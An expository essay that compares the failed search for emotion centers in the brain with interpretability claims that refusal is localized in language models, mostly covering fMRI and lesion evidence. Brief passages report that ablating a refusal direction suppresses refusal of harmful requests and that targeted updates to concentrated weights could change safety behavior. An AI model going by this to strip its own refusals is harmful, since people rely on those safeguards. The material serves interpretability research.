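# What the Failed Search for Emotion Centers in the Brain Implies for Localized Concepts in Neural Networks

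## What it means for a concept to have a place in a brain or a network

Localization is the attempt to find which part of a brain or machine is responsible for something the whole can do. Nineteenth-century physiologists assigned movement and sensation to patches of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and later researchers spent decades looking for similar locations for fear, anger, disgust and sadness. Researchers did not find them when they pooled brain-imaging studies, though some scientists still defend emotion circuits. Researchers in interpretability, a newer field that studies what goes on inside artificial neural networks, now report places inside language models (the programs behind chatbots) for refusal, harm detection and other concepts that bear on safety. How much the failed search for emotion centers should worry these researchers depends on what each field means by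 a place.

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), William James described two ways emotions could have a place in the brain. Physiologists had by then divided the cortex into sensory and motor centers but had left out the emotions. James wrote that either "separate and special centres, affected to them alone, are their brain-seat", or emotions correspond to processes in the sensory and motor centers already mapped, or in others like them. He settled on the second option through introspection. When he imagined fear without the quickened heart, shallow breath and trembling lips, he could find nothing left except a cold intellectual perception. If an emotion is the feeling of such bodily changes, the centers that register sensation are sufficient, and the brain's emotional processes are its ordinary sensory ones "variously combined". A 2012 meta-analysis of imaging studies tested the two options against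 each other. They are now called locationism (each emotion category corresponds consistently and specifically to one brain region or anatomical network) and psychological construction (the brain assembles emotions from general mental operations, none of them specific to one emotion).

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari investigated where in a language model the disposition to refuse harmful requests is located. They used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same design, but only one had gone through safety training. The researchers copied selected weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from the safety-trained model into its partner and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. Weights from the MLPs, the blocks that process each word separately, restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as weights from attention,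 which moves information between words. The researchers then added MLP weights in groups of four layers, choosing the group that helped most at each step. Layers 8–11 were chosen first in all six searches. They concluded that safety alignment is localized, though also sensitive to how the parts interact.

That sounds like James's first option. Whether it is depends on the measurements behind the two claims, which have little in common.

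### What a brain scan measures

Most of the human evidence on emotion centers comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) explains that busy neurons use energy, nearby vessels respond with a surplus of oxygen-rich blood, and the change in oxygen shifts the magnetic signal. This response peaks five or six seconds after the stimulus and takes about twelve to return to baseline.

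A brain scan image is made up of voxels, small cubes of tissue that are typically several millimeters across, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* reports that a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimeters holds about 16,000 to 24,000 neurons and twice as many supporting cells. At that density, a cube three millimeters on a side holds more than 400,000 neurons and about 1.3 million cells in total, which fits the "million or so" in Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* A region that "lights up" is a cluster of tens or hundreds of these cubes. Two populations of neurons with quite different functions can sit inside one voxel and appear in the image as a single population.

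The raw signal means little by itself, so researchers compute a contrast, which is the difference in signal between two conditions at each voxel. For example, they might subtract the signal for neutral faces from the signal for fearful faces. The wording "the amygdala is active in fear" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the fear condition was compared with, and a different baseline can give a different map.

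Even the direction of a change in the fMRI signal can mislead. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen consumption alongside the BOLD signal while 40 volunteers did mental arithmetic, recalled their own past, performed a control task and rested. In about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved the opposite way. Oxygen use did rise across all the voxels with a raised signal taken together, so the warning applies most to decreases and to single voxels. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, describes simultaneous recordings of neurons and blood response in monkeys, in which the blood response sometimes continued undiminished after the neurons had stopped firing. He argues that the signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition.

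Many scanning studies have only twenty or thirty volunteers, which is one reason to pool them. The usual method starts with the peaks each study reports, the coordinates where a contrast was strongest. The meta-analyst puts all the peaks on one standard brain and calculates, for every point, what share of studies found a peak nearby and whether that share is higher than expected by chance. Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, sorted 80 studies of people choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later by contrast, then applied this method to their 1,311 peaks. Comparing impulsive with patient choices, a very common approach, did not reliably produce the expected effects, while contrasts that tracked how much a person valued the delayed reward reliably identified the brain's valuation network. An earlier meta-analysis,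 with between 3 and 13 experiments per contrast, had found significant clusters for every contrast it tested.

A pooled map of this kind measures how well studies agree on where a response occurs. It doesn't measure how large the response was, and a region that fell just short of the threshold in a given study counts the same as a region that didn't respond at all.

### The parts of a language model

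Language models are transformers, a network design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. The survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, sets out how the layers, stacked one after another, update it. If *x* is the vector when it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

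*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

and *x*″ goes on to the next layer. The attention step consists of several heads working side by side, each of which copies information from other token positions to the current one. The MLP works on one position at a time. Inside it are the MLP neurons, each with a pattern of input that activates it and a vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The numbers differ enormously with the grain. In the five small models that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined, there were between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

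Since every part adds to the same vector, researchers can break the final output down into each part's contribution. But this addition can also mislead them about where a concept was added. Whatever layer 8 adds stays in the vector unless a later part cancels it, so a concept that can be read at layer 20 may have been added twelve layers earlier.

A concept may also correspond to a direction, a vector *v* in the space of possible activations. If *v* has length one, the product *x*·*v* measures how much of the concept is present in *x*. Networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is called distributed coding, because the pattern over many units carries the information rather than any single unit. Researchers commonly use both ideas of place together. For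 example, *EmoRSS* (2026), which tries to stop emotional wording from triggering needless refusals, first selects a "refusal-sensitive layer" and then extracts a refusal direction within it.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations without changing the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into hidden layers. Ablation removes a head or neuron, for example by setting its output to zero, or removes a direction *v* by replacing the activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving *x* + α*v*. Patching copies a part's activation from one run of the model into another run on a different input. *Minionese* (2026) recounts published work in which ablating the refusal direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

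### Five claims in one phrase

"X is located in Y" can mean at least five things.

- Consistency: Y is active whenever X is present.
- Selectivity: Y is active more often for X than for other things.
- Specificity: Y is active for X and for nothing else.
- Necessity: take Y away, and the behavior that goes with X fails.
- Sufficiency: switch Y on, and the behavior appears.

Researchers can test consistency, selectivity and specificity by observing activity alone. To test necessity and sufficiency, they must intervene and measure the effect on behavior, since they can't observe a concept directly.

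Suppose someone proposes that a model represents "this request is harmful" in a particular attention head, and tests that head on 100 requests of each of three kinds. The counts are invented.

| Kind of request | Head active | Refused, model intact | Refused, head ablated | Refused, head forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96 | 98 | 95 | 99 |
| Medical | 41 | 3 | 3 | 84 |
| Cooking | 4 | 0 | 0 | 79 |

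The head is nearly consistent, activating on 96 of 100 harmful requests, and it is also selective. It is not specific, because it also activates on 41 harmless medical questions, so inferring a harmful request from an active head (a reverse inference) would often be wrong. As in brain studies, the conclusion depends on the baseline. A tester who used only cooking questions for comparison would have seen 96 activations against 4 and might well have concluded that the head detects harm.

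The last two columns point in opposite directions. Forcing the head on makes the model refuse 79 cooking questions, so the head is sufficient for most of them. Ablating it costs three refusals out of 98, so it is hardly necessary at all. (The medical questions are no contradiction. "Active" here means above some threshold, while "forced on" means held at the level typical of harmful requests.)

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block network, that sufficiency under patching and necessity under ablation depend on two generally unrelated quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. Redundancy alone can make a part sufficient but not necessary. If several parts each carry a strong enough signal to flip the output, patching in any one of them flips it, but removing any one changes nothing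 because the rest remain. Neuroscientists call a related arrangement degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can do the same job.

In practice the scores come in degrees. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, and takes the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. To test necessity, the researchers patch a part's corrupted activation into the clean run and compute

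(patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap).

A score near 1 means the part made little difference, and a score near 0 means the clean behavior collapsed without it. With a clean gap of 4, a corrupted gap of −2 and a patched gap of 1, the score is 0.5. Whether a part with that score counts as "necessary" depends on the threshold one chooses.

Li and Subramani found that parts of a real model can have one of these properties and largely lack another. They studied six ordinary tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, and identified the tenth of the model's parts that mattered most for each example. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in this top tenth for at least half of its examples. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were very consistent but barely specific. By one of the two methods used, a median of 88.6% of the parts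 important for an example belonged to the task's circuit, yet ablating that circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were strongly specific, but their median overlap was 3.9%. For Boolean logic, the same heads and blocks recurred reliably, but removing them did little more harm than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. None of the six tasks concerns safety, so the numbers may not carry over to refusal. But they do show that researchers who call a concept localized have to specify which level of parts they mean, as well as what they mean by "located".

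James's special centers, "affected to them alone", would have to be specific to emotion, and locationism also requires consistency. Zong and colleagues tested sufficiency, since all their hybrids put safety-trained weights into models without that training. They did not remove layers 8–11 from a safety-trained model, so necessity remains open. Those layers are not specific to refusal, because they take part in every word the model produces. The evidence for sufficiency is modest. On a larger set of 100 harmful requests, run with one of the two pairs, the MLP weights of layers 8–11 alone produced 13 refusals, the next best block produced 11, and all the MLP weights together produced 61. In two of the six searches, layers 8–11 only tied with other blocks on refusals, once at zero, and came first on a tie-break that counted other safe answers. The finding also rests on just two pairs of models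 with seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results favor the MLPs and, less firmly, the middle layers as contributors to refusal, but they fall far short of showing a refusal center.

### Why location matters for safety

Much of safety engineering depends on knowing where in a network a behavior or concept is located. Zhang and colleagues describe the practical side of the field as locating the part responsible for a behavior and then steering it. A monitor for harmful intent reads from a chosen layer or direction, whose signal must be consistent to avoid misses and specific to avoid false alarms. The target of an edit meant to remove a dangerous behavior must be necessary for that behavior and for little else, and Li and Subramani point out that both model editing and some safety interventions assume this kind of modularity. Auditors looking for deception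 face the same issue. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the methods of neuroscience and interpretability, list as an open question whether a model's representation of an intention to deceive is localized or distributed. Concentration can also be a weakness. Zong and colleagues warn that if a small share of the weights produces most of a model's refusals, a targeted update to those weights can substantially change how safely the model behaves.

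## The case for emotion centers in the brain

Defenders of emotion centers start from evolution. An animal that meets a predator has to quickly notice it, speed up its heart and freeze or flee. An animal that bites into rotten meat needs a different response. Ancestors with ready-made responses to such dangers would have survived more often than those who had to work out a response each time. On this view, the basic emotions (usually listed as fear, anger, disgust, sadness, joy and surprise) are inherited adaptations, and each should have its own machinery.

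The view's main proponents differ over what people inherit. Paul Ekman described each basic emotion as a family of states that share a facial signal, typical triggers and typical changes in the body. Carroll Izard thought that infants arrive with a few simple emotions, which learning later builds into more complicated ones. Jaak Panksepp traced emotions to anatomical networks that humans share with other mammals. Andrew Calder and other neuropsychologists looked for single regions whose loss takes away one emotion. Ekman wrote that there must be "unique physiological patterns for each emotion" in the central nervous system. Celeghin, Diano and colleagues (2017), who defend basic emotions in *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, point out that this is a claim about patterns. Imaging researchers have most often tested the stronger claim that each emotion has its own region.

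If each emotion has its own machinery in the brain, that machinery should be active consistently and specifically during that emotion. Damaging it should weaken that emotion and spare the others, and stimulating it should produce the emotion.

### Four pairings

The best-supported pairing links fear to the amygdala, an almond-shaped group of cell clusters deep in each temporal lobe. Much of the evidence comes from fear conditioning, which Joseph LeDoux and others studied in rats from the 1980s on. A rat hears a tone and then gets a shock. After some repetitions, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and affects its heart and circulation. Learning, remembering and producing this response all depend on circuits that run into and through the amygdala. Electrically stimulating the amygdala makes rats retreat and strengthens their startle response to sounds.

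Humans show a similar dependence on the amygdala. Amygdala activity rises when people hear a neutral tone that earlier came with a blast of noise, and patients with amygdala damage sweat less than others in such experiments. *Fear and the Human Amygdala* (Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) reports that damage to both amygdalae makes it hard to recognize fear in a face, but not to recognize whose face it is. However, *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that half of these patients recognize fear normally. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* finds that people with psychopathy have the same deficits in startle, conditioning and recognition, and takes this as a sign that their amygdalae work abnormally.

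The response also seems to be automatic, as Ekman's account requires. Celeghin and colleagues describe experiments in which fearful faces activated the amygdala even though viewers were unaware of seeing them. Some researchers propose that the amygdala contains an evolved "fear module" that snakes trigger especially well. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* describes that hypothesis but cites work that found no amygdala activation in rodents showing unlearned fear.

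According to the usual evolutionary account, disgust grew out of a reflex for rejecting bad food. That makes the insula, a fold of cortex that handles taste, smell and gut sensations, a natural candidate for a disgust center. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and a colleague stimulated it in patients in the 1950s, the patients reported nausea and unpleasant tastes, but also warmth and tingling in the lips and hands. Patients with damage to the front of the insula and to the basal ganglia, deep structures best known for their role in movement, have trouble recognizing disgust in faces and voices. They also feel less disgust at the thought of bodily products or repulsive animals. Huntington's disease, which affects both areas, has similar effects.

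Patients with amygdala damage and patients with insula damage together give locationism one of its best arguments. Amygdala damage weakens fear and damage that includes the insula weakens disgust, so a general loss of emotion can't explain both. But the insula patients usually had damage to the basal ganglia too, so their weakened disgust can't be attributed to the insula specifically.

The evidence for an anger center is much weaker. The proposed center is the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. In one experiment, people with more electrical activity over the left prefrontal cortex after an insult were more willing to retaliate by giving the offender hot sauce in a supposed taste test. But lesion and stimulation studies suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex restrains anger. Patients with damage there become irritable and verbally aggressive. Most lesion studies in monkeys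 find more aggression toward other monkeys, and stimulating the region in cats inhibits attack. Celeghin and colleagues count the human cases as evidence for an anger center, but damage to a region that produces anger should make patients calmer.

The case for a sadness center has the same problem. Researchers link sadness to the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner face of each hemisphere, partly because this area helps produce the cries of infant animals separated from their mothers. Its lower part is abnormal in depression, and electrical stimulation there has relieved depression that other treatments had not. But depression involves much more than sadness, and one study found that damage to a neighboring part of the cingulate made patients cry more readily at sad events.

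### A patient without fear

Tests of conditioning and face recognition do not show whether amygdala damage changes what a person feels. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) investigated this with S.M., a 44-year-old woman with damage to both amygdalae but normal intelligence, memory and language.

S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. They took her to an exotic pet store, where she held a snake for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, which the staff had told her might bite, and the researchers had to stop her from touching a tarantula. At a haunted house in a former sanatorium, she rated her fear at 0 throughout.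 She led a group of strangers down the dark corridors, laughed at the actors who jumped out, and frightened one of them by poking him in the head.

Ten frightening film clips produced little or no fear in her, while clips meant to disgust, amuse or sadden her worked as intended. She had not lost the concept of fear, since she knew that most people would find the frightening clips scary. For three months, a handheld computer also prompted her three times a day to rate 50 emotion words. Over 156 ratings, only six words stayed at the lowest level: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. She had been held up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she remembered being angry and upset, but not afraid.

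Feinstein and colleagues concluded that the amygdala's role in emotion is specific to fear. Their evidence counts against one rival account, in which the amygdala picks out whatever is important in the surroundings. Someone who had lost that ability should have taken little notice of the snakes, but S.M. was fascinated by them. However, the study concerns only one person, the researchers took no bodily measurements in the store or the haunted house, and no healthy volunteers kept the same diary. S.M.'s ratings of guilt and shame also stayed at the bottom of the scale, and these are not obviously kinds of fear.

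The conclusion is also narrower than the claim that fear is located in the amygdala. In their account, the amygdala connects the cortex, which represents an outside threat, to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which carry out the fear response. S.M. still had these regions but had lost the amygdala that connects them. They expected the brainstem to trigger fear of internal dangers, such as the pain of a heart attack, without the amygdala. Later work with S.M. led the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading critic of locationism, to say in the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes* that the amygdala is not necessary for fear at all.

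### The pooled scans

Patients with such precise damage are rare, so researchers turned to scans of healthy people. Three meta-analyses between 2002 and 2010 gave locationism some support. *Functional neuroanatomy of emotion* (Phan, Wager and colleagues, 2002) pooled 55 studies with 761 activation peaks from fMRI and PET, an older method that uses a radioactive tracer. It divided the brain into 20 regions and measured how often each emotion activated each region. Fear specifically engaged the amygdala, and sadness was associated with activity in the lower part of the anterior cingulate. The medial prefrontal cortex responded to emotion in general.

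A year later, another team pooled 106 studies with 1,167 peaks and tested whether the peaks for two emotions were spread differently through the brain. Three planes through any point cut the brain into eight blocks. The team searched for the point and block where the two emotions' shares of peaks differed most, then compared that gap with the gaps that random reshuffling produced. The largest gap was 31 percentage points for fear and anger, well beyond chance, and 13 for happiness and sadness, which chance could easily produce. Seven of the ten pairs of emotions differed by more than chance would explain, though one only barely did. The regions most often active for fear, disgust and anger were the ones lesion researchers had proposed.

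Vytal and Hamann's 2010 paper, *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*, reported the strongest result for locationism. They pooled 83 studies and used a finer method, which placed a three-dimensional bell curve, ten millimeters wide at half its height, on every reported peak and added the curves into one map per emotion. They compared each map with 5,000 maps of randomly scattered peaks, then subtracted one emotion's map from another's and tested the difference in a similar way. All five emotions had consistent locations, and all ten pairs of emotions differed in at least one location. The method also separated every pair in the 2003 team's data, so having more studies was not the only reason for the improvement. The results were similar when they analyzed only studies that used facial expressions.

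| Emotion | Phan and colleagues, 55 studies | 2003 meta-analysis, 106 studies | Vytal and Hamann, 83 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Amygdala | Amygdala | Amygdala, insula |
| Disgust | Basal ganglia | Insula, basal ganglia | Insula, inferior frontal gyrus |
| Anger | None | Lateral orbitofrontal cortex | Inferior frontal gyrus, parahippocampal gyrus |
| Sadness | Anterior cingulate (lower part) | Anterior cingulate (upper part), dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | Medial frontal gyrus, caudate head and nearby cingulate |
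| Happiness | Basal ganglia | Anterior cingulate (upper part), dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | Anterior cingulate, superior temporal gyrus |

Only the pairing of fear with the amygdala appears in all three columns. The results for anger agree better than the labels suggest, because Vytal and Hamann's largest anger cluster was in a part of the inferior frontal gyrus that the 2003 team counted as lateral orbitofrontal cortex. But the earlier evidence on anger was slight. Phan and colleagues had only five anger studies. Of the studies in the 2003 data that used faces, the lateral orbitofrontal cortex was active in all four on anger, but also in five of the eight on fear.

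Even the result for fear is less consistent than the table suggests. Barrett and Wager report in *The Structure of Emotion* (2006) that the amygdala was active in 60% of the fear studies in the first meta-analysis and in just under 40% in the second. The critics acknowledge that small samples and strict thresholds may explain why some studies found no amygdala activity. Wager had also worked on the 2002 analysis.

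Vytal and Hamann's comparisons show that some regions are more active for one emotion than for another, but not that any region is active for only one. Their disgust map, for example, included a cluster in the left amygdala, about a quarter the size of the one for fear. They also report that activity in the insula distinguished fear from anger, while activity in the amygdala did not. Their results are therefore compatible with those of the 2012 meta-analysis, which found no region active for one emotion alone.

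Celeghin and colleagues reply that specificity of this kind is the wrong test. The primary visual cortex also responds to sounds and touch, and nobody concludes from this that vision has no basis in the brain. They propose that a region can do several jobs, depending on which other regions it is working with. In one of their experiments, amygdala activity rose and fell with activity in visual areas when people saw fearful faces, and with activity in frontal areas when they saw happy ones. Their proposal preserves the idea of basic emotions, but it gives up the idea that each has a center "affected to it alone", as James might have put it. Only the set of regions the amygdala works with remains specific to fear.

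### Circuits too small for a scanner

Animal research also supports the case for specialized emotion circuits. In *The Biology of Fear*, Adolphs (2013) notes that rodent studies show highly specific circuits for fear, while human imaging seems to show the opposite. Scale may explain part of the conflict. In mice, researchers can work far below the size of a voxel by selecting neurons according to the genes they express and switching only those on or off. In 2010, David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology and its collaborators described two types of neuron in the mouse amygdala that inhibit each other. One type also inhibits the amygdala's output cells and so gates learned fear.

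A year later, Anderson's group used light to activate neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain. Male mice then attacked other males, females and even inanimate objects. Silencing neurons in the same area reduced fighting. Together, these results are evidence that activity in the area is both sufficient and necessary for fighting, and human imaging can't supply such evidence. The area also contained overlapping but distinct groups of neurons for fighting and for mating. A brain scan would probably not separate the two groups, and a meta-analyst would then conclude that the area wasn't specific to either behavior.

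Pooled scans could miss emotion centers of this size. That is a serious objection to treating the scans as a refutation, but it doesn't restore the four pairings. The attack neurons are in the hypothalamus, not the orbitofrontal cortex. Attacking is also not the same as being angry, and a mouse can't report what it feels.

LeDoux later came to a similar view of his own work on fear. According to Celeghin and colleagues, he concluded that the word "fear" had been used for two different processes: detecting and responding to a threat, which can happen without awareness, and consciously feeling afraid. He attributes the first to subcortical circuits such as those through the amygdala. The feeling, in his view, arises in cortical circuits that also serve other conscious experiences and get some of their input from the subcortical circuits. If he is right, the conditioning experiments located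 a defensive response, and felt fear has no center of its own. Feinstein and colleagues link the two processes more closely, because they think a person must enter a bodily state of fear before feeling afraid. S.M.'s calm among the snakes is consistent with both accounts.

An experiment can find the neurons that cause a language model to refuse requests without showing whether those neurons also represent the concept of harm. Similarly, evidence that the amygdala is involved in fearful behavior doesn't show whether it also produces the feeling of fear.

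## The case against emotion centers

If the amygdala were the brain's fear center, scans should show it active in studies of fear and inactive in studies of other emotions. In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), Lindquist, Wager and colleagues looked for such a region for anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, and found none. Every region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. This is the best-known evidence against emotion centers. How much it proves depends on which studies the researchers pooled and what they would have accepted as a center.

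### The studies and the tests

The researchers selected 91 PET and fMRI studies, published between 1993 and 2007, from a collection of 234. These studies supplied 240 contrasts, each comparing one of the five emotions with a neutral condition in healthy adults. According to Lindquist's *Supplementary Materials*, the researchers excluded contrasts between two emotions, decreases in activity, general pleasure or displeasure, and emotions such as surprise and contempt that too few studies covered. They also excluded fear conditioning, the kind of experiment that did most to link the amygdala to fear.

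The meta-analysis separated studies of feeling an emotion from studies of perceiving it in someone else. Studies of feeling used pictures, films, smells, memories or imagined scenes to bring on the emotion. Studies of perception showed volunteers emotional faces or bodies, or played them emotional voices. An earlier meta-analysis had found that feeling and perceiving involve different brain regions, so mixing them could have hidden a real center. The split therefore made the test of locationism fairer, but it left little data on some emotions. According to the supplement's list, at most nine of the 91 studies made people feel fear and at most seven made them feel anger, while 21 made them feel sad.

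For each contrast, the researchers marked every voxel within 10 millimeters of a reported peak, so each contrast counted once no matter how many peaks it had. In earlier meta-analyses, a study that reported 15 peaks for sadness had more than twice the influence of one that reported six. The researchers also gave more weight to larger studies and less to studies whose statistics applied only to the people scanned.

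They then ran three tests. In the density analysis, they looked for voxels where activity was more common for one emotion than for the others, relative to the background level of activity across the brain. In the chi-square analysis, they took the voxels that passed and compared the share of that emotion's contrasts that had activity nearby with the same share for the other emotions.

A voxel can pass the density analysis and fail the chi-square analysis. In an invented example, 40% of contrasts on frightened faces have activity near a certain amygdala voxel, but only 5% have activity near a typical voxel elsewhere. For the other emotions, the figures are 38% and 15%. The amygdala stands out from the background more for fear than for the other emotions, but fear activates it only slightly more often than they do. Lindquist and colleagues called a voxel selective for an emotion only if it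 passed both tests, and specific only if it also showed no activity for any other emotion.

The logistic regressions estimated how the odds of activity in a given region changed with factors that included the emotion, how arousing it was, whether people felt or perceived it, and methods such as showing pictures or asking for memories. They could show that a region's activity depended more on the method than on the emotion. But many of the methods were correlated (studies that used recall rarely used faces, for example), so the regressions could not fully separate their effects, and the supplement describes the regressions as exploratory.

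### Results for the four proposed centers

| Region and proposed emotion | Passed the density analysis | Passed the chi-square analysis too | Raised the odds of activity in the regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala (fear) | Perceiving fear, feeling disgust, perceiving sadness (one voxel) | Feeling disgust | Left: perceiving fear, feeling disgust. Right: high arousal |
| Anterior insula (disgust) | Disgust, feeling anger (two voxels) | Right: perceiving disgust (a few voxels). Left: feeling anger (one voxel) | Left: feeling anger. Right: judging one's own feelings |
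| Lateral orbitofrontal cortex (anger) | Left: feeling disgust. Right: perceiving disgust | The same | Left: feeling anger, sounds, pictures. Right: mainly perceiving disgust and sounds |
| Anterior cingulate (sadness) | Perceiving fear (middle part) | Not tested | Lower part: mental load. Front part: recalling events |

The amygdala results are the most surprising. When people perceived fear in others, 361 voxels in the left amygdala and 250 in the right passed the density analysis, but none passed the chi-square analysis for selectivity. When people felt disgust, 247 voxels across both sides passed the density analysis, and 111 of them were selective. When people felt fear, activity did not increase consistently on either side.

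Lindquist and colleagues conclude that the fear-perception voxels were equally likely to be active for other emotions. A failed significance test doesn't show that, because a real difference may have been too small to detect. The result for felt fear also rests on at most nine studies. The supplement's regression table gives felt fear a negative coefficient in the left amygdala but marks the effect as an increase.

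The researchers propose that the amygdala responds to things that are new, uncertain or important. Of the 57 contrasts on perceiving fear, 53 used startled faces, which the student volunteers rarely see in daily life. Some of the disgust studies showed maggots or mutilated bodies. The explanation also fits other research, which found that unfamiliar stimuli activate the amygdala strongly and that the response fades quickly with repetition. Amygdala activity falls when people prepare to give a speech, which is threatening but offers nothing striking to look at. But only 15 of the 43 contrasts on felt disgust used such unusual images, so novelty explains the disgust result less well than the fear result. S.M.'s fascination with the snakes also counts against this explanation.

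The strongest evidence for locationism came from the insula. Part of the right anterior insula was selective for perceiving disgust. When Lindquist and colleagues combined feeling and perceiving, to make their results comparable with earlier meta-analyses, 35 voxels there were selective for disgust. On the left side, however, only feeling anger reliably raised the odds of activity, which more than tripled. Lindquist and colleagues think the insula makes people aware of bodily sensations, which matter in disgust and in other states. It is also active when people attend to their own movements, have a full stomach or have an orgasm.

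In the orbitofrontal cortex, no voxels passed the density analysis for anger, but 167 voxels on the left passed it for felt disgust, all of them selective. The regressions gave locationism more support, since felt anger roughly quadrupled the odds of activity in the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers accept this as partial support but add that anger also raised the odds in the left insula, the left temporal lobe and other parts of the left frontal lobe. None of these results is very secure, because there were at most seven studies of felt anger.

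The evidence against a sadness center is better, because 21 studies had made people feel sad. No part of the anterior cingulate was more consistently active for sadness than for the other emotions. But asking people to recall events raised the odds of activity in its front part by a factor of 2.5. If studies of sadness relied on recall more than other studies did, the link to sadness in earlier meta-analyses may have been an effect of remembering.

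One result outside the four regions favors the idea of emotion centers. Feeling fear raised the odds of activity more than sixfold in part of the periaqueductal gray, a small brainstem structure that helps control freezing and fleeing, and where Panksepp had placed a fear circuit. But judging a stimulus also raised the odds, and Lindquist and colleagues consider it practically impossible to test such a small structure for specificity with a scanner.

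The headline finding also calls for caution because the test for specificity was so strict. A region failed if it was ever active for a second emotion, and a peak up to 10 millimeters away counted as activity. Imaging studies also produce many false positives, as noted in the supplement, so even a real fear center would probably have failed. The amygdala's selectivity for disgust and the lack of any cingulate preference for sadness are better evidence against the four pairings, because neither result depends on such a strict test.

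### The conflict with the 2010 meta-analysis

In 2010, Vytal and Hamann had found differences in location between all ten pairs of emotions, using many of the same kinds of studies. The results differ partly because Vytal and Hamann compared emotions two at a time, while the 2012 analysis, as Celeghin and colleagues point out, compared each emotion with the average of the other four.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region is active in 50% of contrasts on fear, 50% on disgust, 45% on happiness, 45% on sadness and 20% on anger. Fear and anger differ by 30 percentage points, so a pairwise comparison could easily separate them. But the average for the four emotions other than fear is 40%, only ten points below fear. Activity in the region therefore helps to distinguish fear from anger, even though the region is not a fear center.

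The methods differed in other ways. Lindquist notes that Vytal and Hamann did not correct for studies that reported several peaks close together, so a single study could create much of a cluster. They also combined studies of feeling emotions with studies of perceiving them. This doesn't explain the disagreement over fear, because when the 2012 researchers did the same, the only voxels selective for fear were in visual areas toward the back of the brain. A few voxels in the amygdala were selective for disgust or sadness.

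The two meta-analyses agree that the amygdala is not specific to fear. In Vytal and Hamann's own maps, the left amygdala was consistently active for anger and disgust as well as fear.

### Building emotions from general operations

If emotions have no centers, the brain must produce them some other way. Lindquist and colleagues favor psychological construction, and their version has four main ingredients.

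Someone who hears footsteps behind them on an empty street at night may feel their heart speed up and become unpleasantly alert. These feelings are core affect, the brain's representation of changes in the body, which people experience as more or less pleasant and more or less aroused. Strong coffee or an argument might produce the same sensations. Through conceptualization, the person uses memories of similar situations to interpret the feeling as fear of whoever is behind them. Language helps by grouping instances of fear that vary widely. Someone who flees a dog and someone who locks the door at night may have little in common except that the word "fear" applies to both. Executive attention selects which sensations and memories to use and suppresses the rest. All of these processes can occur without deliberate effort.

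On this view, the amygdala, insula, orbitofrontal cortex and anterior cingulate all contribute to core affect, so all four should be active in many emotions. Regions involved in remembering the past, imagining the future, language and attention should be active too. A region may still be selective for one emotion if that emotion often relies on what the region does. For example, disgust may activate the insula more often than other emotions do because people who feel disgusted usually notice their stomachs.

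The pooled studies fit this account fairly well. Regions for memory, language and attention were consistently active across them, and many of the same regions appear in meta-analyses of decision making and other tasks that have little to do with emotion. The visual cortex was among the most frequently active regions, but the account had no ingredient for vision. Lindquist and colleagues said they might add one.

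But volunteers in a scanner are often asked to recall an event or name the emotion in a face, and they may be using memory, language and attention to do the task, not to have the emotion. The researchers reply that every contrast subtracted a neutral condition, so whatever remained went beyond the demands of the task. They conclude that activity in these regions is integral to producing emotions. The subtraction doesn't justify that conclusion, because a frightening picture can hold a person's attention longer than a picture of a chair even if attention plays no part in producing the fear. Scans alone can't settle whether attention helps produce it.

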